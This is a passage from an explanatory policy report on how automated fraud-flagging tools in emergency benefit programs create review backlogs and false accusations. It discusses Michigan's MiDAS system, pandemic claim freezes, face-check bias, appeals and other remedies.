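Now suppose fraudsters use software to add another 500,000 false applications. The tool works as before, but it now flags 440,000 false applications along with the same 38,000 honest ones. The queue grows to about 956 days.

| Applications | False ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Share of flags that are right | Time to review |
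|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 1 percent false | 8,000 | 39,600 | 17 percent | 95 days |
| 1 million, 5 percent false | 40,000 | 38,000 | 51 percent | 156 days |
| The same, plus 500,000 false | 440,000 | 38,000 | 92 percent | 956 days |

The tool looks most accurate in the last row, where 92 percent of its flags are right, but the honest people it flags also wait longest there. An agency that reported only that percentage could claim a record success while 38,000 families waited more than a year on average. The tool would also miss 110,000 false applications, up from 10,000.

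Hiring won't easily solve this. To clear the first queue of 78,000 in 30 days, the agency would need to review 2,600 cases a day, about five times its capacity. For the second queue, it would need to review almost 16,000 a day. Thomas warns that if false results become too common, an agency can spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than it saves by using it.

The agency could also give most honest applicants a faster answer by reviewing the least suspicious cases first. Staff naturally want to start with the most suspicious, which leaves honest applicants until last. If most of the 38,000 honest applicants were among the first 100,000 cases reviewed, those applicants would have an answer within 200 days instead of up to 956. The agency would catch no less fraud before payment, since it would not pay the remaining cases until it had reviewed them. But reviewing suspicious cases later could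 make it harder to find the people responsible.

Graph analysis could shorten the queue much more. Suppose the 400,000 extra flagged applications came in groups of 100 that shared accounts or addresses. If staff could decide each group as a single case, they would have 4,000 groups to review, and the whole queue would take about 164 days. But a group could include honest applicants who used the same tax preparer, so the agency would need to let individuals contest the decision.

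Backlogs like this also occur in practice, including after payment. In April 2025, the SBA Office of Inspector General's *SBA's Actions to Address Forgiven PPP Loans Subsequently Flagged as Potentially Ineligible* (2025) examined loans that the SBA had forgiven before flagging them, and the agency had still not finished reviewing them.

### Payment freezes during the pandemic

Several states responded to the surge in unemployment fraud by freezing claims that looked suspicious. California used fraud-screening software, then stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims around the end of 2020. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of those claims were later confirmed as legitimate.

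That means at least 55 percent of California's flags were wrong, a slightly higher share than in the first part of the example above. The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily all false, since some honest people may have found work, failed to produce the right document or given up.

Michigan stopped payments on 340,000 claims, about 20 percent of its total, and Pennsylvania stopped 58,000 PUA claims, according to Route Fifty's *Safeguarding Unemployment Insurance Benefits from Fraud*. The article, which promotes commercial identity checks, does not report how many of these claims proved legitimate. It explains that the freezes spread so widely because, when a state identified a fraud network, it flagged everyone whose details resembled the network's until they verified their identity again. This could cut off honest claimants for weeks.

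Freezing an existing claim without warning harms people differently from delaying a first payment. Someone waiting for a first payment may already have borrowed from relatives or delayed a bill, while someone who has been paid every week may have signed a lease because of that income. But a state that exempts existing claims from a new check can keep paying thieves for months. It would be safer to ask existing claimants for verification first, and freeze payments at once only when the evidence of fraud is strong, such as a bank account in someone else's name.

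### Michigan's MiDAS system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), make many fraud findings without human review.

MiDAS looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost the job could appear to have worked all three months while collecting benefits. The system sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The state then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took some people's wages and tax refunds.

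The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

MiDAS relied on fairly simple rules, so a more advanced model would not by itself have prevented this. The agency treated a conflict between two records as proof of dishonesty, when it was only a reason to ask the claimant about it. It also made people answer through an account they had no reason to check. A phone call to the claimant or the employer would have cleared up many cases.

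GAO recommends keeping a "human in the loop", where a person makes the final decision and the software only advises. This isn't enough if the person has no time to disagree. SBA team leaders had five or six minutes for each decision in 2020, and a reviewer who has to clear hundreds of flags a day may approve whatever the software recommends. An agency can test for this by adding cases with known answers to the queue and checking how often reviewers correct the software.

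### Who has trouble with face checks?

Checking applicants' identities with a selfie and a photo of their license reduced suspicious unemployment payments, but some honest people have more trouble completing the check. Applicants need a phone with a working camera, an internet connection and a current identity document, and a family that has fled a flood may have none of these.

The software also rejects some people who have everything they need. The General Services Administration, which provides technology to other US agencies, tested five commercial products on almost 4,000 volunteers. In the results, published in 2024, one product treated demographic groups about equally but rejected around one in ten genuine people. Another was more likely to reject Black participants and people with darker skin.

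In the example above, if the only way to apply had been to pass a check that rejected one genuine person in ten, the check would have turned away 95,000 honest applicants, more than twice as many as the fraud tool flagged. Many could probably pass on a second try or by video call with an employee, but that would add another queue, and people with poor connections would have the most trouble with video.

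### Small first payments

An agency can reduce the harm of a false flag by sending a small payment while it investigates. One state did this for unemployment claimants during the pandemic. If the agency in the example sent $300 to everyone the tool flagged, it would pay $23.4 million, including $12 million to liars. That may be a reasonable price for getting some money to 38,000 honest people who might otherwise wait for months.

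In the flood of false applications, however, the same policy would cost $143.4 million, and $132 million of that would go to people who filed false claims. It would also encourage more false claims, because filing one with AI cost about $30 in the previous section's example, and the guaranteed $300 is ten times that.

The agency would therefore need to run some quick checks before even the first payment. It could require the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number to match, and allow only one payment per person and a few per bank account. A thief with accurate stolen details could still get $300, but would find it harder to do that thousands of times. Honest people who failed the match would need another way to get the money.

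### Appeals that people can use

Appeals can correct mistakes that reviewers miss if applicants learn about the decision, understand the reason for it and can respond in time. MiDAS did not ensure that applicants learned about decisions. The agency could have sent notices by letter and text message as well as through the online account.

Explaining to applicants why their claims were blocked is harder. Route Fifty reports that Colorado officials said a check they called the "18th measure" had stopped over 50,000 fraudulent claims, but would not describe it in case criminals learned how it worked. This secrecy is a sensible precaution against bulk filing, but it means honest applicants have to guess what to prove. An agency could keep its scoring method secret and still tell applicants which fact it doubts, such as whether they live at the damaged address.

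Borrowers who appeal an SBA decision on a PPP loan in time do not have to start repaying the loan until the SBA's appeals office has ruled, according to the National Law Review's *Appeals of Paycheck Protection Program Loan Decisions*. This protection is worth copying, but borrowers have only 30 days to appeal and must use an online portal. The process was designed for reviews of individual loans, and it is not clear that it covers the borrowers whom the SBA suspended in 2026.

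Appeals also take staff time, and fraudsters can file them, perhaps with documents written by AI. If the same people handle appeals and first reviews, a surge in one will slow the other. A separate team with a deadline of a week or two would protect honest applicants better, but the agency would have to pay for it before the emergency, when the team might have little to do.

### Verifying identity in person

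People who fail an online check could show their documents at a post office, job center or disaster recovery center. The Labor Department has arranged for unemployment claimants in some states to do this at post offices. In-person checks are especially useful against bulk filing because a thief abroad with 14,000 stolen identities cannot appear in person for each one. Hiring people to go instead would be expensive and would expose them to arrest.

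If 38,000 honest applicants each needed a 15-minute office visit, the visits would take 9,500 hours in total, which a few hundred offices could manage. Some applicants would be unable to come because of a disability, a washed-out road or a long drive. Staff could visit some of them, as FEMA's inspectors already do, or accept confirmation from a school, an employer or someone else who knows the applicant and can be held responsible.

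### Measuring what the tool gets wrong

To better judge whether these remedies work, agencies could review random samples of both flagged and unflagged applications. Counting successful appeals isn't enough, because many honest people never appeal.

In the first version of the example, about 1.1 percent of unflagged applications are false. The review team could check a random sample of 5,000 in ten days and would find around 54 false ones. From that, the agency could estimate that the tool was missing roughly 10,000 false applications, which it could not learn from the flagged cases alone. Those ten days would lengthen the queue for people already waiting, so an agency should hire separate staff to check the samples. It could also run the tool on ordinary benefit claims before an emergency, while mistakes affect fewer people and staff have time to find the causes.
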